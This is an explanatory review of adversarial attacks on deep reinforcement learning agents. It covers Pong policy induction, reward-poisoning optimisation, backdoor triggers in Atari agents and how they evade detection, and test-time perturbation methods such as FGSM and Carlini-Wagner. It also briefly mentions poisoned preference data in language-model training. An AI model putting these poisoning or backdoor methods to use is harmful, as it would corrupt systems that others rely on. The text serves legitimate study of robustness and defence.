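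An attacker has less time and more possibilities to search when the target is a learning agent. In Behzadan and Munir's experiment, the game supplied eight frames a second, and each observation contained 25,600 numbers. Those numbers form about 328 million possible pairs, compared with about 307,000 for a digit image. Behzadan and Munir had adapted the game to allow for delays caused by the victim's training, and they did not report how long the attack took.

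### The Pong experiments

Behzadan and Munir had the victim play Pong against a simple programmed opponent. The victim received four grey frames of 80 × 80 pixels and could move up, move down or stand still. It chose every move at random at first and made fewer random moves as training went on.

The researchers first tested whether the victim's network was vulnerable. At regular intervals during training, they saved a copy of the network and drew 100 observations at random from its stored experience. They then tried to alter each observation so that the network would select an action other than the one it had ranked highest. JSMA succeeded every time, at every stage of training. The success rate of FGSM, with a fixed limit on the size of the change, fell by about one percent per 100,000 observations as the network learned.

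Behzadan and Munir then trained another network of similar design on the same stored experience and gave it the altered frames. More than 70 percent of the changes affected this network too, whichever method had produced them. Using a replica to plan the attack depends on such transfer, but the test was fairly easy because both networks learned from the same agent's games. It did not resolve the doubt that Huang and colleagues raised about agents with separate experience. Behzadan and Munir also did not report how often the second network chose the action the attacker wanted rather than some other wrong one. This matters because policy induction requires that specific action, and targeted changes had transferred poorly between image classifiers.

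For the full attack, the researchers trained a policy to lose by making its reward the exact opposite of the game score. They then used JSMA on a replica to steer a new victim towards that policy. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an agent trained without interference and stayed low until the experiment ended.

### What the experiment leaves open

The attacker wanted the victim to lose at Pong, but an agent that learns nothing also loses. The falling reward is therefore equally consistent with the victim learning the attacker's policy and with the altered frames merely preventing it from learning to play. Behzadan and Munir could have distinguished between these explanations by choosing a goal that failure alone would not produce, such as parking the paddle at the top of the screen, or by counting how often the victim's moves matched the attacker's policy. They reported neither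 test, and they did not compare the attack with random noise of the same size.

They also measured the reward while the attack was still running. The victim chose every move from an altered frame, which alone can make a well-trained agent lose. To find out how much the attack had damaged the policy itself, they would have had to test the agent on unaltered frames.

The agent was weak even without an attack. After regular training, which took about 16 hours, it won only 51 percent of the time against an opponent of modest skill. Two weeks of training raised this above 80 percent, but the report describes no attack on the stronger agent. It also mentions no repeated runs, which matters because Henderson and colleagues found that results can differ between runs by chance. That September, Behzadan and Munir (2017) described the same experiment again in *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks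 on Complex Adaptive Systems*, adding that the attacked agent's reward diverged from the normal curve after 12 epochs. In that paper they averaged a simulated attack on a power grid over 100 repetitions, but they gave no number of repetitions for Pong.

The study shows that a Q-network is vulnerable to adversarial examples throughout training, and that an attacker without access to its weights can find many of them. The results make it likely that constant interference ruins training, but they do not demonstrate policy induction.

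### Agents that recover

In December 2017 Behzadan and Munir, by then at Kansas State University, ran one of the missing tests. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), they attacked DQN agents in the standard Atari versions of Pong and Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. This attacker knew the victim's weights and used FGSM with a limit of 0.004, about one step of 8-bit brightness. It aimed only to make the victim choose an action other than its best one. The attack began when the agent had almost finished learning, and it altered each frame with a fixed probability, an idea from Jernej Kos and Dawn Song.

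When the attacker altered 20 or 40 percent of the frames, the agent's return fell steadily and then recovered. At 80 and 100 percent, it did not recover before the experiment ended. The researchers then let the agents play on unaltered frames. Those that had recovered did almost as well as agents that had never been attacked, while those attacked at the higher rates played badly. This showed that the damage can continue after the attack stops, which the January experiment could not show.

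Behzadan and Munir suggested that recovery starts once the store of experience contains enough altered frames for random samples to represent them. This would explain the delay, but not why agents attacked on 80 percent of frames failed to recover, since their store fills with altered frames even sooner. Perhaps an agent needs a good share of unaltered frames to keep its Q-values accurate while it adapts.

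The agents trained under attack also coped better when the attacker later altered every frame of a game. Adversarial training uses this effect as a defence. Agents that explored by occasionally making random moves lost less return during training than agents that explored through noise in their weights (a method called NoisyNet), but the NoisyNet agents began to recover sooner.

### Poisoning the rewards

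In both studies, the attacker left the rewards unchanged. Changing them is a more direct way to control what the victim learns, and in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) worked out how to do it with the smallest possible change. Their victim learns from a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities from these records, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker sees all the records, knows the algorithm, and can change any reward.

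Let r⁰ be the original rewards, r the altered ones, and π† the policy that the attacker wants. The attacker solves

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m

for every state s and every action a other than π†(s). Here Q is the table of Q-values that the victim will compute from the altered records, and the margin m > 0 makes the wanted policy the only best one. This is a convex problem, so standard software finds the best solution.

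If the victim keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, the attacker can always choose rewards that produce the wanted policy, whatever it is. One way is to aim for a table in which every wanted action has the Q-value m and every other action has 0. The best value in any next state is then m, so the rewards that produce this table are m − γm for wanted actions and −γm for the rest. Smaller changes to the rewards are usually enough.

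In the smallest example from Ma and colleagues, an agent in one of two states can stay or move to the other. Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. With γ = 0.9, staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has 9, so the agent stays. An attacker who wants moving to have the higher Q-value by at least 1 has to swap the rewards, which also swaps the Q-values. The change has a Euclidean size of 2 because four rewards each change by 1.

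How much the attacker must change the rewards depends on how much worse the wanted policy is under the original rewards. Let Δ be the largest gap in Q-value between the best alternative and the wanted action, plus the margin. With T records, of which at least n cover each pair of state and action, the smallest change that works, measured by Euclidean distance, lies between ½(1 − γ)Δ√n and ½(1 + γ)Δ√T. In the example, Δ is 2 and the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. An attacker can compute these bounds from the data before deciding whether to attack.

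The researchers also attacked a controller for a simulated vehicle that was learning to drive to a fixed point. They changed the rewards in 400 records by a total of 0.73, while the size of the original rewards was 112.94. The vehicle learned to drive close to a different point they had chosen, and its policy matched the one they intended to every reported digit. A controller that had merely failed to learn would not head for the attacker's destination, so this result gave evidence, missing from the Pong experiment, that the attack had controlled what the controller learned.

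But Ma and colleagues attacked victims that used tables and linear models, for which an attacker can calculate exactly what the victim will learn. No such calculation exists for a deep network. Even against the linear controller, the attacker could only teach policies that would be optimal for some reward function of the right mathematical form. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines which attacks are possible in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of known features.

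Stored data also makes the attack easier. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* points out that an attacker who targets an agent during play must alter each reward as it arrives, without seeing later data. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from nearly the same optimisation problem as Ma and colleagues, but studies how to protect the learner.

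Attacks on deep learners can be much cruder. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of a deep RL controller for a wireless network, the attacker waits until the agent is doing well and then reverses the sign of its reward or shrinks it. The agent learns that good actions are harmful. Like the Pong attack, this disrupts learning without controlling what the agent learns instead. According to the overview in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), others have applied poisoning to actions, to the environment's transitions, and to several agents learning together. That paper concerns poisoned preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's choices between answers.

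### Backdoors

Owners will not use an agent if they notice that it plays badly, but an agent with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its observations. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) built backdoors into agents trained with an actor-critic method similar to A3C to play six Atari games. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the top left corner of the latest frame.

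The study covered two kinds of attacker. A strong attacker trains the agent for a customer and can change observations, actions and rewards. A weak attacker supplies only the training environment, so it can change observations and rewards but not the agent's actions.

The strong attacker trains the agent to take a target action whenever it sees the patch. It adds the patch to a few frames at regular intervals. In half of these frames it forces the target action and sets the reward to +1, and in the other half it forces a different action and sets the reward to −1. Both halves are necessary because if every action in a patched frame earned +1, none would have an advantage over the others. The weak attacker lets the agent pick an action, then rewards it if it matches the target and punishes it otherwise. In an untargeted version, the attacker rewards random actions so that the patch makes the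 agent behave erratically.

For the targeted attacks, Kiourti and colleagues needed to alter as few as 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025 percent. With the patch in view, the agents took the chosen action 99 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers also counted how many frames passed in Breakout before an agent lost a life:

| Breakout agent | Mean frames to losing a life, with patch | Without patch |
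|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker, chosen action | 24 | 660 |
| Weak attacker, chosen action | 26 | 621 |
| Random actions | 20 | 741 |
| Normal training | 723 | 613 |

The ball takes about 20 frames to return to the paddle, so an agent that sees the patch tends to miss the ball the next time it comes down. Without the patch, the agents with backdoors lasted about as long as the normal one. The spread was wide in every case (364 frames or more without the patch), so the differences in the last column mean little.

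These agents clearly learned behavior that the attacker chose, so *TrojDRL* is better evidence of control over a deep RL agent than the Pong study. But the attacker had more power, because it could set the rewards. It also had a simpler task, since taking one fixed action when a patch appears is much easier to teach than a whole policy that responds to the ball's position.

The backdoors were hard to find with methods designed for classifiers. Activation clustering looks for an unusual group among a network's internal responses to its training data. It failed, probably because so few frames contained the patch. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that pushes the network towards a single output. It recovered something close to the patch for the chosen-action backdoor but not for the random one, which has no single output to search for.

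Later researchers reduced the number of altered frames further. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes two such methods. BadRL alters only the states that matter most to learning, and SleeperNets chooses which parts of an episode to change only after it is complete. Other researchers looked for triggers that don't require altering what the game sends to the agent. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), the environment itself produces the triggers. In BackdooRL, also from 2021, the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent. The 2026 paper also generates printable triggers, and reports better results than with earlier backdoors on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

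All these attackers interfere while the agent is learning, but *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is not always necessary. Its InfrectroRL attack edits the weights of a trained agent directly and needs no training data. Its other attack, TrojanentRL, tampers with the part of the training software that holds recent experience, and the backdoor survives even if the owner retrains the whole model. In six Atari games, both attacks rivalled the best earlier backdoors, and InfrectroRL evaded two leading defences. An agent trained on clean data could therefore still have a backdoor, which is a reason to look for defences that work while the agent is in use. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes one based on Monte Carlo planning, which simulates possible continuations before choosing an action.

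## What did the first test-time attacks on Atari agents show?

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that had finished learning. They released their paper on 8 February 2017, and it also appeared in the workshop track of that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Their attacker altered every observation during a game while the agent's weights stayed fixed. They compared how much return agents trained with three different algorithms lost, and tested how much damage the attack still did when the attacker couldn't see the weights.

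### Adapting FGSM to a policy

Since a game frame has no label for the correct move, Huang and colleagues used the policy's own top action in its place. If a* is the action that the policy π rates highest for the input x, the loss is

J = −log π(a* | x)

Raising J makes a* less likely. The method assumes a* is a good action. Against a poor player, the method could replace a mistake with a better move, so it makes sense to test it on agents that play well. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had used the same substitution to attack image classifiers without knowing the true labels.

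A3C and TRPO train networks that output action probabilities, so the formula applies to them directly. A DQN agent, however, gives its top action a probability of 1, and a tiny change to the input rarely alters that. J therefore stays at 0, and its gradient is zero for almost every input. To get a useful gradient, Huang and colleagues passed the Q-values through a softmax:

π(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b)

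They did this only to compute the attack, and the agent still took its top action during play. With Q-values of 0.6 for "up" and −0.2 for "down", the softmax gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. The gradient of the loss works out as

∇J = Σₐ π(a | x) [∇Q(x, a) − ∇Q(x, a*)]

so the attacker shifts the input in a direction that raises the other Q-values relative to the top one. Actions that are already close to the top count for more. The size of the gradient doesn't matter, because FGSM uses only its signs.

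### Three limits on the change

The attack needs a limit on the size of the change, and Huang and colleagues tried three. Write g for the gradient ∇J and d for the number of inputs. If the limit applies to each input separately (the max norm, ℓ∞), the best change under FGSM's linear approximation is the familiar one:

η = ε · sign(g)

If the limit applies to the Euclidean length (ℓ₂), the best change points along the gradient:

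η = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂

If the limit applies to the sum of all the changes (ℓ₁), the attacker ranks the inputs by gradient size. Starting with the largest, the attacker moves each input to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its gradient, until the total change reaches εd.

An Atari observation has 28,224 inputs, so with ε = 0.001 the budgets are:

- for the max norm, a change of up to 0.001 in every input;
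- for the Euclidean norm, a length of 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168;
- for the ℓ₁ norm, a total change of 28.2, enough to switch about 28 inputs from black to white, or more if they start out grey and have less far to go.

These limits differ in strictness, although ε is the same in all of them. Changing every input by 0.001 gives an ℓ₂ norm of 0.168 and an ℓ₁ norm of 28.2, so the strongest max-norm change also fits within the other two limits. But under the ℓ₁ limit, an attacker can concentrate the whole change on 28 inputs, which the max-norm limit forbids. In general, the ℓ₁ limit permits every change the ℓ₂ limit does, and the ℓ₂ limit permits every change the max-norm limit does.

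How much this freedom helps the attacker depends on the gradient. Suppose that 100 inputs around the ball have gradients of size 0.1 and all the others have gradients of size 0.001. To a linear approximation, the max-norm attack then raises the loss by 0.04, the Euclidean attack by 0.17, and the ℓ₁ attack by 2.8. If all the gradients had the same size, the three attacks would raise it equally.

### The experiment

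Huang and colleagues used DQN, TRPO and A3C to train agents for each of four Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. All the agents used the same small network, with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units, so network architecture can't explain any difference between the algorithms.

For each of the 12 combinations of game and algorithm, the researchers trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80 percent of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one policy that qualified. The reported returns are undiscounted and averaged over ten games.

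One to three policies per combination is a small sample for comparing algorithms, since one unusually fragile policy could noticeably change the result for its algorithm. Training them was still a reasonable amount of computing for 2017, because each policy took between one and a half and two days.

### The loss of return

Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases the max-norm attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. The ℓ₁ attack did the most damage for a given ε, as expected from its looser limit, so this result doesn't show that changing a few pixels is inherently more effective than changing all of them slightly. FGSM still worked when it changed single pixels by large amounts, though its linear approximation could easily have failed there.

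In one example from Pong, the ℓ₁ attack drew a false ball below the real one. The DQN agent had chosen a good move for the original image, but with the false ball added, it missed the real ball and lost the point. A person could see this change and guess why it worked. The max-norm attack on another Pong frame also made the agent miss, but its change was invisible and had no obvious meaning.

Huang and colleagues reported no test with random noise, so their results alone don't rule out that the agents were fragile to any disturbance. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) soon compared random noise with adversarial changes, using A3C agents that play Pong. Sun, Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on several games, with much smaller changes, in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021). Random noise that changed each input of a DQN agent by up to 0.0002 left its Pong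 return at 21, the best possible score. Huang and colleagues' attack, held to the same limit, lowered it to −10. So the direction of the change caused the damage, as the linear argument for FGSM predicts.

### Attacks without the victim's weights

Huang and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, using another trained agent as a substitute for the victim. In one scenario, the attacker lacks only the victim's random starting weights and trains the substitute with the same algorithm. In the other, the attacker also doesn't know the algorithm or its settings, and uses a substitute trained with a different algorithm. In both scenarios, the attacker has access to the game.

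The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the victim. Attacks computed on a substitute network trained with the same algorithm were less effective than those computed on the victim's own network, and attacks computed on a substitute trained with a different algorithm were less effective still. But in most games, even this last kind significantly lowered the victim's return, especially at larger values of ε.

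This resolved a doubt about transfer that Huang and colleagues had raised. The two networks in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* had learned from the same stored games, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments each agent collected its own experience, and the attacks still transferred. The agents apparently learned to respond to similar patterns in the images, although they had never trained on the same sequence of frames.

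The ℓ₁ attack transferred best. For most combinations of game and algorithm, it did nearly as much damage when computed on a substitute network trained with a different algorithm as when computed with the victim's own weights, possibly because its changes can resemble objects in the game. A false ball should mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball, whereas an invisible pattern spread over thousands of pixels may depend more on the weights of one network.

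All of Huang and colleagues' agents shared one architecture, so they didn't test how well attacks transfer when the attacker guesses the wrong kind of network. The attacker also needs a simulator of the victim's task and the time to train a good substitute. Those were easy to get for Atari, but would be harder to get for a robot built by somebody else.

Later work on simulated robots found that transfer can be very uneven. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared policies trained with different algorithms for the same robot. For the one-legged hopper, 98 percent of the adversarial states found for a policy trained with PPO, a successor to TRPO, also worked against one trained with A2C, a non-asynchronous variant of A3C. Only 13 percent of those found for the A2C policy worked against the PPO policy. Whether an attack transfers depends on which policy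 is the substitute and which is the victim, so an average over many pairs can obscure large differences between them.

### Changes smaller than one step of brightness

Surprisingly, changes of 0.001 were enough, even though they are less than half of one step of 8-bit brightness. If the original value lies on one of the 256 levels, saving the image in 8 bits rounds the altered value back to it, which removes the attack.

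Goodfellow and colleagues had used this case to introduce adversarial examples, arguing that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input, because such changes carry no information about the scene. The Atari agents did respond to them. This is strong evidence that the networks were oversensitive, but it does not show that an attack through an 8-bit camera would work.

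Rounding does not stop the other attacks in the same way. The ℓ₁ attack mostly moves pixels to black or white, so nearly all of its change survives. The Euclidean attack with ε = 0.001 partly survives if it is concentrated on few enough inputs. If it is spread evenly over k inputs, it changes each by 0.168/√k. This is more than half a level only if k is below about 7,300, roughly a quarter of the total.

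Later experiments that allowed larger changes also succeeded. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) limited the change to each pixel to one level, or 1/255. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step and pulls the result back within the limit. Ten steps per observation reduced an ordinary DQN agent's score from 21 to −21 in Pong, the worst possible score, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. In BankHeist, the score fell from 1,308 to 56. The attack could still change a pixel by a fraction of a level, which an 8-bit image cannot store, but such an image can store a change of one full level.

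*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested attacks with perturbation limits from 0.006 to 0.014, or about 1.5 to 3.6 pixel levels. Single-step FGSM attacks reduced the returns of A2C agents from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 13,564 to below 200 in Qbert. Random noise of the same size did not lower the return in either game, but it reduced the return in Space Invaders from 634 to 459.

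In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) avoided the rounding problem by changing pixel values only by whole numbers on the scale from 0 to 255. Their attacker didn't know the policy's weights, but could submit images to it and read the probability it assigned to each action. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, searched for the position and brightness of the pixels to change. In Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked frame lowered the return by more than half for all four algorithms tested. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced a DQN agent's score from about 10,000 to 0.

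Rounding therefore does not protect Atari agents from attacks in general, since somewhat larger changes survive it and do at least as much damage. But all these attackers worked inside the software. In Huang and colleagues' formulas, the attacker recomputes the change to all four images in each observation. The agent has already received three of those images at earlier steps, so somebody who tampered with the video signal could not alter them again. A physical attack would also have to work under different lighting and from different viewing angles.

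### The apparent weakness of DQN

Agents trained with DQN lost the most return, especially under the max-norm attack in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agents also differed in ways other than their training algorithm, so DQN itself may not be the cause. If it is, a developer could reduce the risk by picking another algorithm.

The softmax is an unlikely explanation. Huang and colleagues used it only to find the changes to the input, and the agent still chose its actions by its ordinary rule. A poor choice of softmax could make the attack miss some of the agent's weaknesses but could not create new ones. However, one step of FGSM might suit Q-values better than action probabilities, which would have made the A3C and TRPO agents look more robust than they were.

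How the agents chose their actions could matter more. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it switches completely as soon as another action's Q-value becomes the highest. A3C and TRPO train policies that draw their actions at random from a set of probabilities, so an attack that lowers the best action's probability from 0.7 to 0.3 still leaves the agent taking it 30 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that random choice can help in principle, using an example with three states. In it, an attacker swaps what the agent observes so that the normally optimal policy always picks the wrong action and earns nothing, while an agent that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns something. The example doesn't show that random choice helps in Atari games.

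Sun and colleagues proposed an explanation based on training. A classifier learns to score the correct label well above the others, whereas DQN only learns to estimate each Q-value accurately. If two actions are almost equally good, accurate estimates will be almost equal too, so a small change to the input can reverse their order. To test this, they attacked a DQN agent for Pong and an image classifier with a similar network, each time targeting a random wrong output. With changes of up to 0.005, they succeeded in 100 percent of attacks on the agent and 15 percent of those on the classifier.

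This comparison probably exaggerates the danger. Several of Pong's six joystick actions move the paddle in the same way, and most moves matter little while the ball is far away, so many of the changed actions would not have lost the agent any points. The experiment also compared DQN with a classifier, not with A3C or TRPO.

Sun and colleagues came closer to a direct replication when they ran the attack from Huang and colleagues on DQN and A2C agents, with averages over 1,000 games. They gave the attack a different budget for each agent. The returns before and after it, in the five games for which they tested both algorithms, were:

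| Game | Budget for DQN | DQN return | Budget for A2C | A2C return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 → −10 | 0.0005 | 20 → −4 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 → 819 | 0.001 | 1,615 → 1,062 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 → 30 | 0.001 | 258 → 139 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 → 17,012 | 0.002 | 34,367 → 9,198 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 → 3,820 | 0.005 | 1,752 → 356 |

In Pong, Alien and Tutankham, the A2C agent lost less even though the attacker could change its inputs more, which supports the original finding. The results for RoadRunner and Seaquest are inconclusive because the A2C agent lost a larger share of its return, but the attacker was also allowed changes four times as large in RoadRunner and ten times as large in Seaquest.

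Other attacks have given mixed results. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used a slower method that searches for a change that makes the agent choose its least preferred action. DQN was more vulnerable than A3C in most of their five games, but not in Pong, where Huang and colleagues had found one of the clearest differences. Lin and colleagues suggested that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally plays Atari games better. The results for Alien suggest this isn't the full explanation, because the DQN and A2C agents played equally well there before the attack, yet the DQN agent lost half its return and the A2C agent about a third.

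*RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) also ranked DQN last. Using at most five perturbations, its attacker reduced a DQN policy's return by 462.5 points, a PPO policy's by 268.2 and an A2C policy's by 224. But Qu and colleagues found the opposite in Space Invaders, where an A2C agent scored higher than a DQN agent without interference and then lost its return faster as they changed more pixels. They used the same network for both. Their method assumes an agent that always takes its top action, so their A2C agent may not have benefited from acting at random.

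The clearest reason for caution comes from the BankHeist results in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), which tested the same agents under several attacks with a limit of 1/255. Under the attack from Huang and colleagues, the A2C agent kept 972 of its 1,228 points, while the DQN agent fell from 1,308 to 210. Under ten steps of PGD, they fell to 67 and 54. The A2C agent had looked much more robust only because the first attack missed damaging changes within the same limit. Huang and colleagues used only single-step attacks, so their A3C and TRPO agents could have had the same hidden weakness.

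The agents also differed in their code and training. The three algorithms came from three different codebases, and Henderson and colleagues' results for TRPO show that the choice of codebase alone can make a large difference. Huang and colleagues trained the A3C and TRPO agents on 200 million steps each, but describe the DQN training only as two days on a different type of machine. How a DQN agent explores during training can also affect its robustness. Behzadan and Munir found signs that agents that explored through occasional random moves resisted test-time attacks better than NoisyNet agents.

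DQN agents seem easier to mislead with a single small gradient step, since two groups found this with separately trained agents. The evidence that DQN produces less robust policies in general is much weaker, because the difference can nearly vanish under a stronger attack and sometimes reverses.

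## How do the timing and the aim of an attack change its effect?

Huang and colleagues altered every observation to push the agent away from its preferred action, regardless of which action replaced it. But many moves in a game hardly matter, and some wrong moves do far more harm than others. In three other papers from 2017, researchers tried to exploit this by choosing which frames to alter and which wrong actions to cause.

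### Altering fewer frames

Jernej Kos and Dawn Song worked independently of Huang and colleagues and submitted *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* to the same ICLR workshop. They trained an A3C agent to play Pong from 42 × 42 pixel frames and attacked it with FGSM, again treating the agent's top action as the correct label.

For comparison, they also added a random amount between 0 and β to every pixel. Noise with β = 0.02 barely affected the agent, while noise with β = 0.05 made it play much worse. FGSM succeeded with far smaller perturbations (they tested ε = 0.001 and 0.005), and they put its advantage at an order of magnitude or more. Because their noise never darkened a pixel, it also brightened the image by β/2 on average, which may have caused part of the harm at β = 0.05.

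Kos and Song then varied the timing of the attack:

| When the attacker acts | Altered frames per game | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Computes and adds a new change at every frame | All | Agent fails |
| Alters every tenth frame only | About 125 | Weak |
| Computes a change every tenth frame and reuses it in between | All | Same as a new change every frame |
| Alters a frame only if its estimated value exceeds 1.4 | About 120 | Strong |

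In Pong, altering only every tenth frame had little effect, presumably because the nine unaltered frames in between give the agent time to correct its paddle. Reusing each change on those nine frames restored the full effect, because consecutive frames are so alike that a change computed for one still misleads the agent several frames later. With reuse, the attacker still alters every frame but has ten times as long to compute each change, which would help against an agent that acts in real time.

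For the value-guided attack, Kos and Song used the value network that A3C trains alongside the policy. At each frame, the attacker computes V(s) from the true image and adds the perturbation only if the estimate is above the threshold of 1.4. A point in Pong is worth 1, so a value that high means the agent is on course to gain more than one further point, net of losses and after discounting. Kos and Song wanted to disrupt the agent when it was close to scoring. This attack altered almost the same number of frames as the evenly spaced one but did much more damage, so the difference must come from the choice of frames.

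However, V(s) measures how good a situation is, not how much the next move matters. Suppose that in one situation every move leads to a return of 1.5, while in another the best move leads to 0.6 and the worst to −0.4. A threshold of 1.4 selects the first situation, where the choice of move makes no difference, and skips the second, where the worst move lowers the return by a full point. In Pong the value seems to be a good enough guide, but Kos and Song tested no other game.

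They also tried to defend the agent by continuing its training after normal training ended, with either random noise or FGSM perturbations added to every frame. Once it played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. If the noise or perturbations during retraining were large enough, the agent became resistant to FGSM, even when the attack's perturbations were much larger or smaller than those used in retraining. Retraining on FGSM perturbations seemed to work better than retraining on noise.

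Kos and Song called these results preliminary, and another of their experiments gives a reason for caution. They mapped how the agent's action changed as they moved away from a single frame, in the FGSM direction along one axis and in a random direction along the other. At each point they drew seven actions from the policy and kept the most common. The map was a patchwork of different actions, and retraining seemed to break it up further. Pong's six joystick actions have only three distinct effects, but the patchwork remained after Kos and Song merged equivalent actions. Wrong actions therefore still lay close to the original frame, where a more thorough search than one FGSM step might find them. Kos and Song acknowledged that optimisation-based attacks might succeed against the retrained agent, but considered them extremely slow for attacking a player.

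### Attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action

Lin and colleagues (March 2017) looked for a more direct measure of how much the next move matters. They began by writing down the attacker's whole problem. In an episode of L steps, the attacker solves

minimise R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L) subject to b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where R is the expected return, δₜ is the change to observation t, bₜ is 1 if the attacker makes that change and 0 otherwise, and Γ is the largest number of observations the attacker may alter. Even with the changes fixed, an episode of only 100 steps allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to choose the steps. The attacker can't judge the steps one by one either, because each wrong action changes everything the agent observes afterwards.

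Lin and colleagues therefore settled for a rule of thumb. They gave each observation a preference score, the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

The attacker alters the observation only if c reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the agent has three actions. If their probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, c is 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87 and the attacker acts. If they are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, c is 0.05 and the attacker waits. The reasoning is that a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly when any action will do and concentrates it when one action is needed. In an illustration from Pong, a perturbation at time step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, had no effect on the score. A perturbation at step 84, as the ball arrived, changed the agent's action from "up" to "down" and it missed.

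For DQN agents, Lin and colleagues took the softmax of the Q-values, as Huang and colleagues had. They first divided the Q-values by a constant T, called the temperature, which they set to 1. With Q-values of 0.6 and −0.2, the score is then 0.38, but with T = 0.1 it would be above 0.99. Scaling up the rewards has the same effect as lowering T, so a threshold that suits one game may be useless in another with larger or smaller rewards.

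Duplicate actions also distort the score. If an agent splits its probability equally between two joystick actions that both move the paddle up, c is only about 0.5, even though the agent is almost certain to move up. A strong preference is weaker evidence of danger than it appears, because a policy can settle on one of several equally good actions.

The experiments used agents trained with DQN and A3C to play Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. At each chosen step, the attacker tried to make the agent take its least preferred action. On average, attacking 25 percent of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them.

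This is good evidence that most of the perturbations in a constant attack are unnecessary, but it does not show how much the preference score contributed. Lin and colleagues did not compare their timed attack with attacks on a random 25 percent of steps, a comparison Kos and Song in effect made by altering evenly spaced frames. Also, an agent that already loses every point in Pong can't do any worse, so some of the attacks on the remaining 75 percent of steps may have been unable to lower the return further.

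Later attacks altered even fewer steps. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports success after altering only one or two, with a method that relies on knowledge of the task. Instead of using that knowledge, its second method trains an attacker to choose when to attack and which wrong action to cause.

### Forcing a particular action

Lin and colleagues needed to make the agent take one specific action. FGSM is poorly suited to this because it takes a single step and stops, whether or not the network has switched to the wanted output. They instead used a method from image classification, described by Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which searches for the smallest change to the input that makes a network give a chosen output.

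The requirement that the network choose t is hard to handle directly, since the choice flips suddenly from one output to another. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty that falls gradually to zero as t catches up. If Zᵢ is the network's score for output i before the softmax, the penalty is

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), 0)

and the attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + λ f(x + δ)

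Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "up", 0.5 for "stay" and −1.0 for "down", and the attacker wants "down". The penalty is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3. If a change to the image lowers "up" to 1.0 and raises "down" to 1.1, the penalty is 0. Only the size of the change then counts, so the optimiser shrinks it until "down" scores just above the other actions.

The weight λ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the optimiser barely changes the image and never reaches the target. If it is too large, the optimiser reaches the target but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner repeated the search with different weights to find the smallest one that succeeded. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they wrote it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and let the optimiser vary w, which can take any value.

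The max norm is hard to minimise directly because it depends only on the largest change to any pixel. Reducing that change can let the second largest grow, so the search can swing back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a limit τ, and lowered τ by 10 percent each time all the changes fell below it.

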